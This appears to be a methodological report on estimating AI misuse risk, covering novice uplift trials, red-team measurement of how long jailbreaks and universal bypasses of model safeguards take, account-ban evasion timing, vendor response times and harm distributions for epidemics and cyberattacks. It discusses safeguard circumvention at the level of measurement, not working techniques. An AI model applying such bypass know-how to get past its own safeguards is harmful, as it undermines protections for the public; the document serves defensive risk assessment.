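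The groups seem to have made different mistakes. Virologists' forecasts were furthest from both success rates, but the ratio they implied is close to the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. They mainly misjudged how well novices would do with just the internet. Superforecasters were close on the internet group and mostly misjudged how much AI would add. If the organisers had asked only about the group with AI, they would have seen that both sets of forecasts were too high, but not that the errors were different.

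Parry and colleagues caution that the samples were small, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. One trial is not a good reason to stop consulting virologists. The trial's designers also overestimated both rates, even after pilot tests and expert advice, so the difficulty of estimating them is not limited to one profession.

Experts had earlier underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test. OpenAI's o3 had matched the best virology team by April 2025, years before most respondents to the earlier survey expected it. Forecasters then overestimated how much such AI would help a novice with lab work. If a review asks only about the model's overall uplift, two errors like these could cancel out unnoticed. It is safer to show experts a measured baseline where one exists, ask separately about the model's help, and accept wide ranges until someone has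 run a trial.

### Why the overall forecast moved so little

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial results and one another's predictions. Their median estimate of the chance that a human-caused outbreak would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them.

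That is a one-third reduction in the estimated risk, which is modest for forecasters who had expected a success rate of 27% and saw 5%. One reason is that the trial addressed only a small part of the question. "Human-caused" outbreaks also include laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists or states, none of which depends on whether AI can teach a novice to do laboratory work.

The forecasters' answers to hypothetical questions allow a rough estimate of how much does depend on it. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine that a repeat of the trial with newer models found various success rates for the AI group. The median risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. These points lie close to a straight line:

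**annual risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × share of novices who succeed**

If no novices succeeded, the line would still give a risk of 0.2%, so about two thirds of the 0.3% seems to come from things the trial could not change. This is approximate, because each point is a median and the median answers to different questions may come from different people. The remaining 0.2% also explains how a fivefold uplift in the laboratory, from 5% to 25%, could little more than double the overall risk.

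Also, the trial tested models from 2025, while the forecast was for 2028, so a forecaster could fully accept the trial's result and still expect later models to help more.

The 0.3% also casts some doubt on the earlier survey's conditional estimates. The median expert in that survey put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the best virology team. AI had already done so when Parry and colleagues began their survey, yet the starting forecast was again 0.3%. The two surveys used different panels and defined the outbreak differently, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a reviewer should be wary of entering 1.5% in a risk model just because the condition has been met.

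### Evidence from 2026

The participants' conversations with the models suggest that newer AI could do better in a repeat of the trial. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, re-examines a task in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

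But many of the 56 had requested several sets of materials and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 people used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. The 12 successes are therefore 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29 who could have succeeded. The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because people who chose correctly were perhaps more capable to begin with. Even so, bad advice from the models explains part of the trial's disappointing result, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

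Forecasters who had seen the trial results predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. In light of the new analysis, the 7% figure may be an overcorrection.

AI already helps novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers eight sets of such tasks, with ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 from scientific or technical ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports the study's main result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This figure measures accuracy on computer tasks and applies at most to the steps of a pathway that people carry out on a computer, so reviewers should not multiply a laboratory success rate by it.

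Anthropic's evidence on trained people is harder to convert into an estimate of uplift. Anthropic paired five PhD biologists with specialists in using AI and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of plant specialists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team attempted it without one, so any estimate of uplift depends on their opinion.

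More laboratory trials would help, but they are slow. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The essay for METR proposes running such trials about every six months, with quicker tests in between. This plan relies on companies being able to strengthen a model's safeguards after a trial reveals a problem. Reflection AI cannot do that for copies of Beam that people have already downloaded.

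## Estimating how long it takes to get past the safeguards

A company that runs a model on its own servers can repair a safeguard after release. Its safeguards only have to hold long enough for attackers to give up or for the company to notice a gap and close it. Reviewers therefore need estimates of how long it takes to get past the safeguards. These estimates also help them work out how often attackers would succeed with the safeguarded model.

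### Hours instead of yes or no

By December 2025, UK AISI had found universal bypasses (jailbreaks that work across a wide range of harmful requests) in every system it had tested. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The question of whether safeguards can be broken therefore has much the same answer for every model, and reviewers can't use it to tell strong safeguards from weak ones.

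They can learn more from how long it takes to find a bypass. UK AISI's experts took 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. The industry as a whole may not have improved as much, since UK AISI also reports that the strength of safeguards varies between models. The ratio is also hard to interpret without the actual times. A rise from one minute to 40 minutes would deter hardly anyone, but most people would give up if the time rose from three days to 120 days.

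Testers sometimes measure effort in other units, such as dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models to find how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not get past those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

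OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts attempts instead. In one of its tests, the model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is much harder than having a good average, because a model that refuses 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 independent attempts without a failure. OpenAI ran this test without the classifiers that protect the released product, so the results describe only one layer of the safeguards.

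OpenAI's automated search for universal bypasses of GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 GPU hours. A reviewer has to convert all these figures into costs and compare them with a particular attacker's budget. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has up to $30,000 and could easily afford a $300 bypass. At an assumed price of $1 per GPU hour, the same novice could pay for about 4% of OpenAI's search.

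### Three times to estimate

"How long will the safeguards last?" could refer to any of three quantities.

| Quantity | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | It depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumvention time | One attacker starts trying to get the blocked help | That attacker gets it | The attacker's skill, money and hours of work |
| Discovery time | The company releases the model | Someone finds a bypass and shares it | How many people are looking |
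| Response time | Someone shares the bypass | The company closes it or restricts access | Monitoring, staff and willingness to interrupt the service |

Circumvention time is measured in hours of work, while the time until a new bypass is published and the time the company takes to close it are measured in calendar days. Suppose an attacker working alone would need 400 hours to find a bypass. Suppose also that someone publishes a new one, on average, 200 days after the company closes the last, and that the company takes 10 days to close it. A working bypass is then public for 10 days out of every 210, or about 5% of the time. If the company took 60 days, the share would be 23%. While a bypass is public, the circumvention time for anyone who has seen it is close to zero, even if they would need 400 hours to find one alone.

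Physical security uses similar ratings for barriers. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, gives a safe a rating such as TL-15 or TL-30 if skilled testers with tools fail to get in within 15 or 30 minutes of working time. A bank chooses a delay long enough for its guards to arrive, but the delay helps much less if no alarm goes off when the burglar starts work.

AI companies can also detect attempts to get past their safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI's testers eventually needed sophisticated techniques to find universal bypasses of the company's biological safeguards, and their attempts set off many warnings. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but it would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker doing the same work.

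Safeguards differ from safes in that an attacker can copy someone else's bypass with almost no effort, while a burglar who opens one safe has to start again on the next. Safeguards that take a long time to bypass in a test therefore protect much better against isolated attackers than against people who share what they find.

### Measuring circumvention time with a test team

Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could measure circumvention time and use it to estimate risk. Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole pathway. They keep the set from the people building the safeguards, who might otherwise tune them to the test. A red team then tries to get the requests answered. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model's answer without safeguards). A curve for each tester then shows how many requests they have got answered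 after a given amount of work.

Account bans need to be measured separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for bypasses. In the main test, instead of banning testers, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds a time penalty to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and experts adjust for illegal methods that the team can't use. For example, if a tester gets the blocked help after 40 hours but would have lost five accounts, and each ban takes 20 hours to get around, the circumvention time is 140 hours. Most of that delay comes from the bans, so a mistake about how long they take to get around would matter more than a mistake about the model's refusals.

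Updating the safeguards during the test raises a similar difficulty. The hypothetical developer does this every 24 hours to block newly found bypasses. A tester could get every request answered before the next update, while a real attacker might use only three answers a day. The developer therefore also updates the safeguards whenever a tester has had three requests answered.

The curves are useful only if the testers try hard. A half-hearted team takes a long time to find anything, which makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with proven skill, pay them for success, drop the weakest performers, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the company. They also let testers start with whichever requests are easiest. These choices should make the measured times shorter than a typical novice's.

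Organisers also have to convert test hours into the units they use for attackers' patience. A circumvention time of 480 hours is 60 days for someone who works eight hours a day, but 240 days for someone who works two hours each evening. The second person may give up long before the first.

### Turning delay into a success rate

The model combines the test results with two kinds of expert estimate. One is how long attackers will keep going, given as a distribution because some people stop after a month and others continue for half a year. The other is the chance of success after a given amount of time, both without the AI model and with the unsafeguarded version. For each situation,

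**expected annual harm = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t***

where *a* and *D* are the attempts per year and the harm per success, as before, *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how attempts are spread over different lengths. The integral is simply the average success rate, giving each length of attempt its proper weight.

Nobody has to estimate *p*(*t*) for the safeguarded model directly, because it follows from the unsafeguarded curve:

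***p*<sub>safeguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unsafeguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q*)**

Here *r* is the number of blocked requests that the attacker has had answered, *Q* is how many they would make per day with an unsafeguarded model, and *E*(*r*) is the circumvention time for *r* requests. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and would make two requests a day. This takes 30 days with the unsafeguarded model. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker reaches the same point on day 90. The chance of success after 90 days with the safeguarded model is therefore the same as after 30 days with the unsafeguarded one.

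The following figures are for a new invented pathway. The attacker has to do 60 days of work to get past the safeguards, and after that the model helps freely.

| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Success without AI | Success with the unsafeguarded model | Success with the safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30% | 0.5% | 3% | 1% |
| 180 days | 10% | 3.5% | 5% | 4% |
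| **Average** | | **0.5%** | **2.0%** | **0.7%** |

People who stop after 30 days never get the blocked help. Those who last 90 days have 30 days left to use it, so their chance falls from 3% to 1%. Those who last 180 days have 120 days left, and the curve without safeguards gives a 4% chance at 120 days. The average is 30% × 1% + 10% × 4%, or 0.7%. The model's uplift is 1.5 percentage points without safeguards and 0.2 points with them. Multiplying the averages by the number of attempts per year would give the annual risk.

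The safeguards also raise the share of successes that come from the most patient tenth of attackers, from a quarter to more than half. An organiser who has a little more time with the experts should use it to estimate how many attackers would continue for months, because the delay already stops those who wouldn't.

In one circulating version of the paper, the formula for harm without AI appears to contain a slip. It uses the unsafeguarded curve, although the paper's definitions and its explanation of this step call for the curve without AI. Anyone who applied the formula as printed to the paper's example would get a baseline of 2.0% instead of 0.5%, and the safeguarded model would appear to lower attackers' success by 1.3 points.

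### When the shifted curve goes too low

Even with the right baseline, the shift can produce the strange result that a safeguarded model appears to make the public safer than having no AI, because attackers waste time on the safeguards. If getting past the safeguards took 90 days, only the people who last 180 days would get any help, and they would have 90 days left to use it. Their 3% chance of success would bring the average to 0.3%, compared with 0.5% without AI.

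Some attackers might waste their time like this, but others would give up on the model and work without it. A cautious reviewer can assume that attackers choose whichever route gives them the better chance of success. The average then stays at 0.5%, with no increase from the model.

The variation in circumvention times also matters. Suppose half of the attackers get past the safeguards immediately, perhaps because they know someone who has a bypass, while the other half need 120 days, so the average is still 60 days. The first half succeed 2.0% of the time, and the others, who do better without the model, succeed 0.5% of the time. The overall rate is 1.25%, and the uplift is 0.75 percentage points, nearly four times the figure in the table. Organisers should therefore use the full spread of test results in the calculation instead of the average.

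### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model. They themselves make the cautious choices in the last two rows of the table.

| Assumption | How it could fail | A cautious choice |
|---|---|---|
| Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt | The model helps some people succeed within days | Count shorter efforts as attempts |
| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time | News of an attack inspires others | Use the highest plausible number |
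| Attempts are independent | Attackers share a bypass | Give some attackers a circumvention time of zero |
| AI affects the risk only through the time that an attempt takes | AI also makes successful attacks more harmful | Use a higher harm figure for the situations with AI |
| Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with the unsafeguarded model | They seek only the most useful answers | Let testers choose the easiest requests |
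| Attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more | Someone collects months of help in one day | Set the daily number at the highest useful level |

Whether attackers succeed independently of each other doesn't change the average number of successes, so it matters less for expected harm than it seems. But it greatly affects the chance of several successes in the same month. Sharing a bypass is worse than ordinary dependence because it also makes each attacker more likely to succeed.

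The assumption about requests could make the safeguards look too strong. Suppose each of 60 answers takes a day to get past the safeguards, but 10 of them provide nearly all the benefit. An attacker who knows which 10 to ask for faces a delay of 10 days instead of 60. Novices may not know which 10 to ask for, which provides some protection. Specialists could tell the organisers whether a few answers matter much more than the rest.

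A developer could make the cautious choice in every row, though the combined result may then be far above any realistic risk.

### One month to respond

These calculations describe the safeguards on the day of the test, but new bypasses will appear after release. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, keeps the red team working afterwards, and corrects any problem within one month of learning that the risk is heading above the threshold. If it can't repair the safeguards in time, it restricts access to the model.

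Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the one-month figure is arbitrary. To check whether a correction within that time would be fast enough, they simulated a universal bypass that suddenly removes all protection. Attempts begin at random dates, and attackers who are partway through keep their progress and continue at the pace the unsafeguarded model allows. The risk rises gradually because attackers still need time to turn the model's help into a successful attack. With the example inputs, the risk passes the threshold three months after the bypass appears, so a correction within one month would come in time.

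The developer has to both notice and fix the bypass within the three months. If the fix takes a month, that leaves two months to discover the bypass. The developer would probably discover a public bypass sooner than that, but a small group might keep one secret for longer.

The lag would also be shorter if the risk had started just below the threshold, or if news of the bypass had drawn in new attackers, whom the simulation doesn't include. If an attacker could cause large-scale harm within days of getting the help, Clymer and colleagues agree that one month would be too slow, and they leave such threats as an open problem. The same difficulty arises if an attacker can collect all the useful answers in a day and work from them later, because the attacker still has the answers after the bypass is closed.

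Developers learn about bypasses in several ways. In 2025 Anthropic offered rewards for reports of universal bypasses and paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets. In 2026 it was setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and OpenAI had a similar programme for Astra.

There is little public evidence on how quickly companies respond. OpenAI fixed two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Those flaws could have let an outsider take over a user's session. Retraining a misuse classifier may take much longer than fixing flaws of that kind.

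Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5 is closer to the case reviewers care about. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a bypass. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. By 30 June it had a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and it restored access on 1 July.

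The repair took up to 18 days, but the public could use the bypass for only about three, because Anthropic had taken the model offline. A reviewer estimating response time should ask for both figures, and also whether the company would withdraw a profitable model without a government order, which this case doesn't show.

The episode also shows why "bypass" must be defined before anyone times one. Amazon's technique got the model to identify some software flaws that weaker models could also find, and Anthropic classed it as minor. Another person claimed a bypass shortly after the launch, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied it was a real bypass. The discovery time for Fable 5 was at most three days if any forbidden answer counts, but if only a universal bypass counts, Anthropic knew of none after three weeks.

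### What a test without a bypass shows

Anthropic says that government, private and internal teams tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch without finding a universal bypass. This is encouraging, but weaker evidence than it sounds.

Suppose a team finds no bypass in 1,000 hours of testing. If testers find bypasses at a steady rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1,000λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3 per 1,000 hours. Higher rates would make this result even less likely, so 3 per 1,000 hours is a 95% upper bound on the rate rather than a best guess. The true rate could be much lower. At one bypass per million hours, for example, the team would almost certainly have found none either.

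The bound allows far more bypasses from the whole user base than from a lone attacker. At the highest rate it allows, someone who works for 100 hours has a 26% chance of finding a bypass. But if 10,000 curious users each spend half an hour a week trying, they put in 5,000 hours a week and could find up to 15 bypasses in that time. Many of those might be the same bypass, but one is enough to let other people past the safeguards if the finder shares it.

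More testing lowers the bound slowly. To show with the same confidence that these users would find fewer than one bypass a month, the team would need about 65,000 hours of testing without a bypass. No ordinary test before release is that long, so evidence about discovery time has to come largely from rewards for outside testers and from monitoring after release.

A single bypass would not change the bound much either. One bypass in 1,000 hours gives an upper bound of 4.7 per 1,000 hours, compared with 3 for none. A reviewer who approves a model after a test with no bypasses but rejects it after one is reacting to a small difference in the evidence about the rate. The bypass still matters because the developer now knows of a particular gap and has to close it.

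The calculation also treats all hours as interchangeable. If a bypass takes 300 hours of sustained work by one person, 100 testers who spend 10 hours each won't find it. Hours spent on an early version may not count in full if the developer has since changed the safeguards. If the testers are skilled, the bound is cautious for novices, but a large user base will include a few people more skilled than the testers. The rate can also jump when someone invents a new technique.

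### Rating the bypasses that people find

Once someone reports a bypass, the developer has to decide how urgently to respond. Anthropic has drafted a scale for this with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It covers bypasses that help with cyberattacks, and runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Here "severity" refers to how serious the bypass is, rather than to the damage from a successful attack. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic rates a bypass on four criteria:

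- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill in using AI someone who already has the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the bypass gets CJS-0 and the rating stops there. Otherwise, the scores on the four criteria add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level if they think it understates the risk, for example because a fix is unlikely soon, but they can't lower it.

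The criteria correspond roughly to quantities in a risk model. Capability gain is a form of uplift, and breadth affects how much of a pathway the bypass opens. Ease of weaponization affects how much work remains for someone who has the technique, and discoverability affects how soon others will have it. A reviewer estimating risk should keep the four scores as well as the total. A powerful bypass that only a few specialists could find might get the same total as a weaker one that anyone can look up, but the developer may have months to deal with the first and only hours for the second.

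Ratings also go out of date. Discoverability rises to its maximum when someone publishes the technique, and capability gain falls as ordinary tools improve. If a developer gives a bypass low priority because only one trusted tester knows about it, the developer has to rate it again once others learn of it.

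## Estimating the harm of a successful attack

The invented example has so far used the same harm, $50 million, for every successful attack. That figure is an average, and few attacks come anywhere near it. Suppose an expert expects 1,000 successful attacks to divide up like this:

| Loss to the victim | Attacks | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | 900 | $3 million | $2.7 billion |
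| $10 million to $100 million | 80 | $30 million | $2.4 billion |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 15 | $260 million | $3.9 billion |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 3 | $3 billion | $9 billion |
| More than $10 billion | 2 | $16 billion | $32 billion |
| **All** | **1,000** | **$50 million** | **$50 billion** |

If the organisers ask this expert for the loss in a typical attack, the natural answer is about $3 million. With 1.5 successes a year, the formula then gives an expected harm of $4.5 million a year instead of $75 million. Most of the difference comes from the two worst attacks, which cause 64% of all losses.

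Even experienced experts can make this mistake, because an investigator who has worked on 100 such attacks has an 82% chance of never having seen one that cost more than $10 billion. In the severity question, the organisers therefore ask how many of 1,000 successful attacks would cost more than each of several amounts, and they calculate the average from the answers.

### The median and the mean

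Analysts often describe harm of this kind with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve. Harm at least ten times the median is then as likely as harm at most a tenth of the median. Two percentiles determine the whole distribution.

Suppose an expert thinks that an epidemic started by an attacker would kill between 0.1 million and 10 million people, as 5th and 95th percentiles. The median is √(0.1 × 10), or 1 million. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, σ, is ln(10) ÷ 1.645, or 1.40. The mean is then

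**median × e^(σ²/2) = 1 million × e^0.98 ≈ 2.7 million deaths**

About three quarters of epidemics would kill fewer people than this. The deadliest 5% account for 40% of the expected deaths, and the least deadly half account for 8%.

Righetti uses the same range in the model of lone attackers, with a mean of about 2.5 million deaths. The top of the range is slightly below COVID-19. The bottom represents Ebola, although the largest Ebola epidemic killed only about 11,000 people. Lowering the bottom to 10,000 would cut the median to about 320,000 but raise the mean to 2.9 million, because a wider lognormal also has a longer upper tail. An expert who lowers the bottom of a range probably doesn't intend to raise the mean, so the organisers should show experts the mean that their percentiles imply.

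### Where to cut the tail

Nobody has deliberately caused an epidemic on this scale, so Righetti relies on natural ones. The historical estimates average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, excluding one source with a much higher figure. Without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. In the lognormal above, such epidemics have only a 0.05% chance and contribute about 3% of the mean. (Righetti's instructions to reviewers put the chance at 1%, which is far too high for these percentiles.) The lognormal's mean is similar to the historical averages, but far less of it comes from these very large epidemics.

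That may be right for deliberate epidemics. The forecasters Righetti consulted, especially the subject specialists, thought human-caused epidemics on that scale were far less likely than the historical data implies. But the historical data doesn't settle how heavy the tail is. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, concluded from epidemics over the past 2,500 years that deaths are extremely fat-tailed, which means the largest events dominate the total. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalyses the same 72 epidemics and finds that distributions without fat tails could explain them equally well.

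If the distribution of deaths has a fat tail, the average depends heavily on the largest death toll the analyst includes. In an invented example, the chance that an epidemic kills more than *x* people is √(10,000/*x*), for any *x* above 10,000. Half of these epidemics kill fewer than 40,000 people. The average is 1 million deaths if the analyst leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million, 3.2 million if the cutoff is 1 billion, and 8.9 million if it is 8 billion, roughly the world's population. More records would not steady the average much because, as *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) explains, the average of a sample from a tail this fat keeps growing as the sample grows.

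Cutting off the distribution of deaths at the size of the population is sensible, because no epidemic can kill more people than that. Cutting it off at the 95th percentile is harder to defend. In the lognormal example, where the 95th percentile is 10 million deaths, dropping the epidemics above it lowers the mean from 2.7 million to 1.7 million. Counting each of them as 10 million deaths instead lowers the mean to 2.1 million.

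Whatever cut reviewers choose, they have to apply it to every scenario they compare. In another of Righetti's scenarios, AI also helps attackers identify viruses that could cause an epidemic. The range widens to 0.1 million to 100 million deaths, and the average rises to 10 million. A lognormal with that range has a mean of about 29 million, which falls to 10 million only if epidemics with more than 100 million deaths are left out. But the baseline average of 2.5 million is close to the mean with nothing left out. By the published figures, AI makes the average epidemic four times as deadly, but the factor would be about 11 with no cut in either scenario and about 6 with the top 5% dropped from both.

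### Near misses

For cyberattacks, the record of very large losses is much shorter. In 2017 two computer worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world and locked or destroyed data. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. A lognormal distribution with these figures as its 5th and 95th percentiles has a mean of about $4 billion.

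Both attacks could easily have been worse. WannaCry contained an off switch, which a researcher triggered after about seven hours, and NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine. At least a month before each attack, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that both worms used, so many potential victims were already protected. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions could have caused around $100 billion of damage in 2017. Raising the 95th percentile of damage from $10 billion to $100 billion increases the mean from $4 billion to $27 billion, and the chance that a worm causes more than $10 billion of damage from 5% to 50%.

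The $100 billion figure is a judgement. Halstead and Righetti roughly extrapolate that WannaCry would have caused $6 billion in losses if it had kept spreading at its early pace for another 2 hours, and more than $3 trillion if it had done so for another 13 hours. They discount the highest figures because defenders would have disconnected their systems, and because a company that has already shut down loses little more when the rest of its computers fail. Scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's range from $85 billion to $193 billion. Defences have also improved since 2017, which makes losses on that scale harder to cause today.

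Near misses are a good reason to widen the range, but a worst case does not automatically belong at the 95th percentile. If only one worm in 100 would cause more than $100 billion in damage, the mean is $13 billion, half what it would be with $100 billion at the 95th percentile. The organisers should therefore ask how often the lucky break would have happened, for example how many of 100 worms like WannaCry someone would stop on the first day.

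### Which harms count

The $10 billion estimate of NotPetya's damage depends on whose losses are counted. It rests mainly on an academic study by Crosignani and colleagues, who found $1.8 billion of direct losses at eight companies and $7.3 billion of lost revenue among businesses further down the supply chain. The scenario sheet in the invented example counts only the victim's direct losses, so it would leave out four fifths of this damage. The study excludes governments and Ukrainian companies, although about three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti add a rough allowance for them and get $17 billion. But some of the lost sales went to rival firms or came later, so society lost less than the affected companies did.

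Counting deaths raises similar problems. One of Righetti's historical sources lists 2.5 million recorded deaths from COVID-19 in its first 72 weeks, while excess deaths over three years came to about 20 million. If one expert has the first figure in mind and another the second, the death tolls they associate with "an epidemic like COVID-19" will differ by a factor of eight.

Reviewers who want a single total have to convert deaths into money. Righetti follows US government guidance and uses $8.75 million per death, but cites other methods that give as little as $1.3 million. If economic losses add $0.57 million per death, an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people costs about $23 trillion at the higher value and $4.7 trillion at the lower one. Epidemiologists can't determine which value is right, so reviewers should also report deaths and economic losses separately and let the decision-maker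 choose how to value a death.

A threshold set in both deaths and dollars implies an exchange rate between them, even if nobody states it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines harm as catastrophic if it exceeds 1 million deaths or $100 billion. At $8.75 million per death, 1 million deaths equal $8.75 trillion, nearly 90 times the dollar threshold. The survey's organisers warn that their levels may not be equivalent across types of harm. Two experts could therefore give the same probability of catastrophe while picturing events of very different sizes.

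### Expected harm or the chance of exceeding a limit

*Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments* (2020) argues that when records can't determine an average, calculating one is pointless and analysts should use other measures of risk. The chance of exceeding a limit is a good candidate. In the invented fat-tailed distribution, raising the cutoff from 100 million to 8 billion deaths multiplies the average by nine, but raises the chance of more than 1 million deaths only from 9.1% to 9.9%.

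This measure treats an epidemic just above the limit the same as one that kills a hundred times as many people. Giving the chance for two or three limits reduces this problem. In Righetti's baseline, the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.15%. With the lognormal above, the annual chance of one that kills more than 1 million people is about 1 in 1,300, and more than 10 million, about 1 in 13,000. Reviewers can report these chances next to the expected harm, with the cut stated. They should calculate both from the same distribution, since an expert who estimates them separately may give inconsistent answers.

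Mixing up the two measures can also put a result on the wrong side of a threshold. OpenAI defines severe harm by the size of an event. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths a year in the main AI scenario at about $100 billion and concludes that this meets the definition, but the 12,000 is an average over many years, nearly all of them without an epidemic. Any epidemic in the model would qualify, because by definition it kills more than 10,000 people. The figure to compare with a limit is therefore the annual chance of an epidemic, which AI raises from 0.15% to about 1%.

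### When safeguards change who succeeds

The earlier calculations used $50 million as the harm per success in all three situations. That is wrong if safeguards mainly stop less skilled attackers and skilled attackers do more damage. Suppose a successful attack does $20 million of harm when a less skilled group carries it out and $200 million when a skilled group does. Each row below has the same total number of successes as before.

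| Situation | Successes per year, less skilled | Successes per year, skilled | Average harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.3 | 0.5 | $133 million | $106 million |
| Unsafeguarded model | 5.0 | 1.0 | $50 million | $300 million |
| Safeguarded model | 0.7 | 0.8 | $116 million | $174 million |

The safeguards still cut the number of successes by three quarters, from 6 to 1.5, but they cut the harm by less than half. The safeguarded model now adds $68 million a year instead of $35 million, so it exceeds the $50 million limit it met before. A test of the unsafeguarded model would have given the right average for that model, $50 million, but not for the other two rows.

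The effect of AI depends just as much on which attackers succeed. Righetti uses the same death toll for every type of attacker, but one reviewer expected biology PhDs to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as graduates. If epidemics started by PhDs were 100 times as deadly as the rest, AI would roughly double the expected deaths in Righetti's main scenario instead of raising them sevenfold, because most of the attackers it adds are less skilled.

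Safeguards could also lower the average harm per successful attack by stopping less skilled attackers. Respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey expected safeguards to work mainly against such attackers, but also thought they were more likely to cause massive damage by accident, through poorly targeted attacks. The two worms of 2017 are mixed evidence for this. The more skilled group made NotPetya, which did about ten times as much damage as WannaCry, but much of that damage fell outside the country the group was targeting.

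Organisers can deal with this by asking the severity question, including how often an attack spreads beyond its target, separately for each skill group. They then weight the answers by each group's share of the successes, which they have to estimate separately for each of the three situations.

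## Combining the estimates when the quantities depend on each other

The organisers can multiply their estimates of attempts, success rates and harm. The average success rates are already worked out for the invented pathway in which attackers need 60 days of work to get past the safeguards. Suppose there are 200 attempts a year, each success does $50 million of harm, and the decision-maker will accept at most $30 million a year of added harm on this pathway.

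| Situation | Attempts per year | Success probability | Expected harm per year | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 200 | 0.5% | $50 million | – |
| Unsafeguarded model | 200 | 2.0% | $200 million | $150 million |
| Safeguarded model | 200 | 0.7% | $70 million | $20 million |
| Safeguarded model, and its release raises attempts by half | 300 | 0.7% | $105 million | $55 million |
| Safeguarded model, with a shared bypass for one month | 200 | 2.0% for one month, then 0.7% | $80.8 million | $30.8 million |

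The safeguarded model passes if the number of attempts stays at 200 and the safeguards hold all year. If the release attracts 50% more attackers, the added harm is nearly twice the limit. The added harm also slightly exceeds the limit if a bypass circulates for one month and attempts begun in that month succeed as often as they would without safeguards.

These two problems can also arrive together. Suppose news of the bypass doubles the number of attempts in that month. The added harm is then $47.5 million. An organiser who multiplies the yearly averages (217 attempts and a 0.81% success rate) gets only $37.6 million, because the averages hide the fact that the extra attempts come when success is most likely. For any two quantities *X* and *Y*,

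**average of *X* × *Y* = (average of *X*) × (average of *Y*) + covariance of *X* and *Y***

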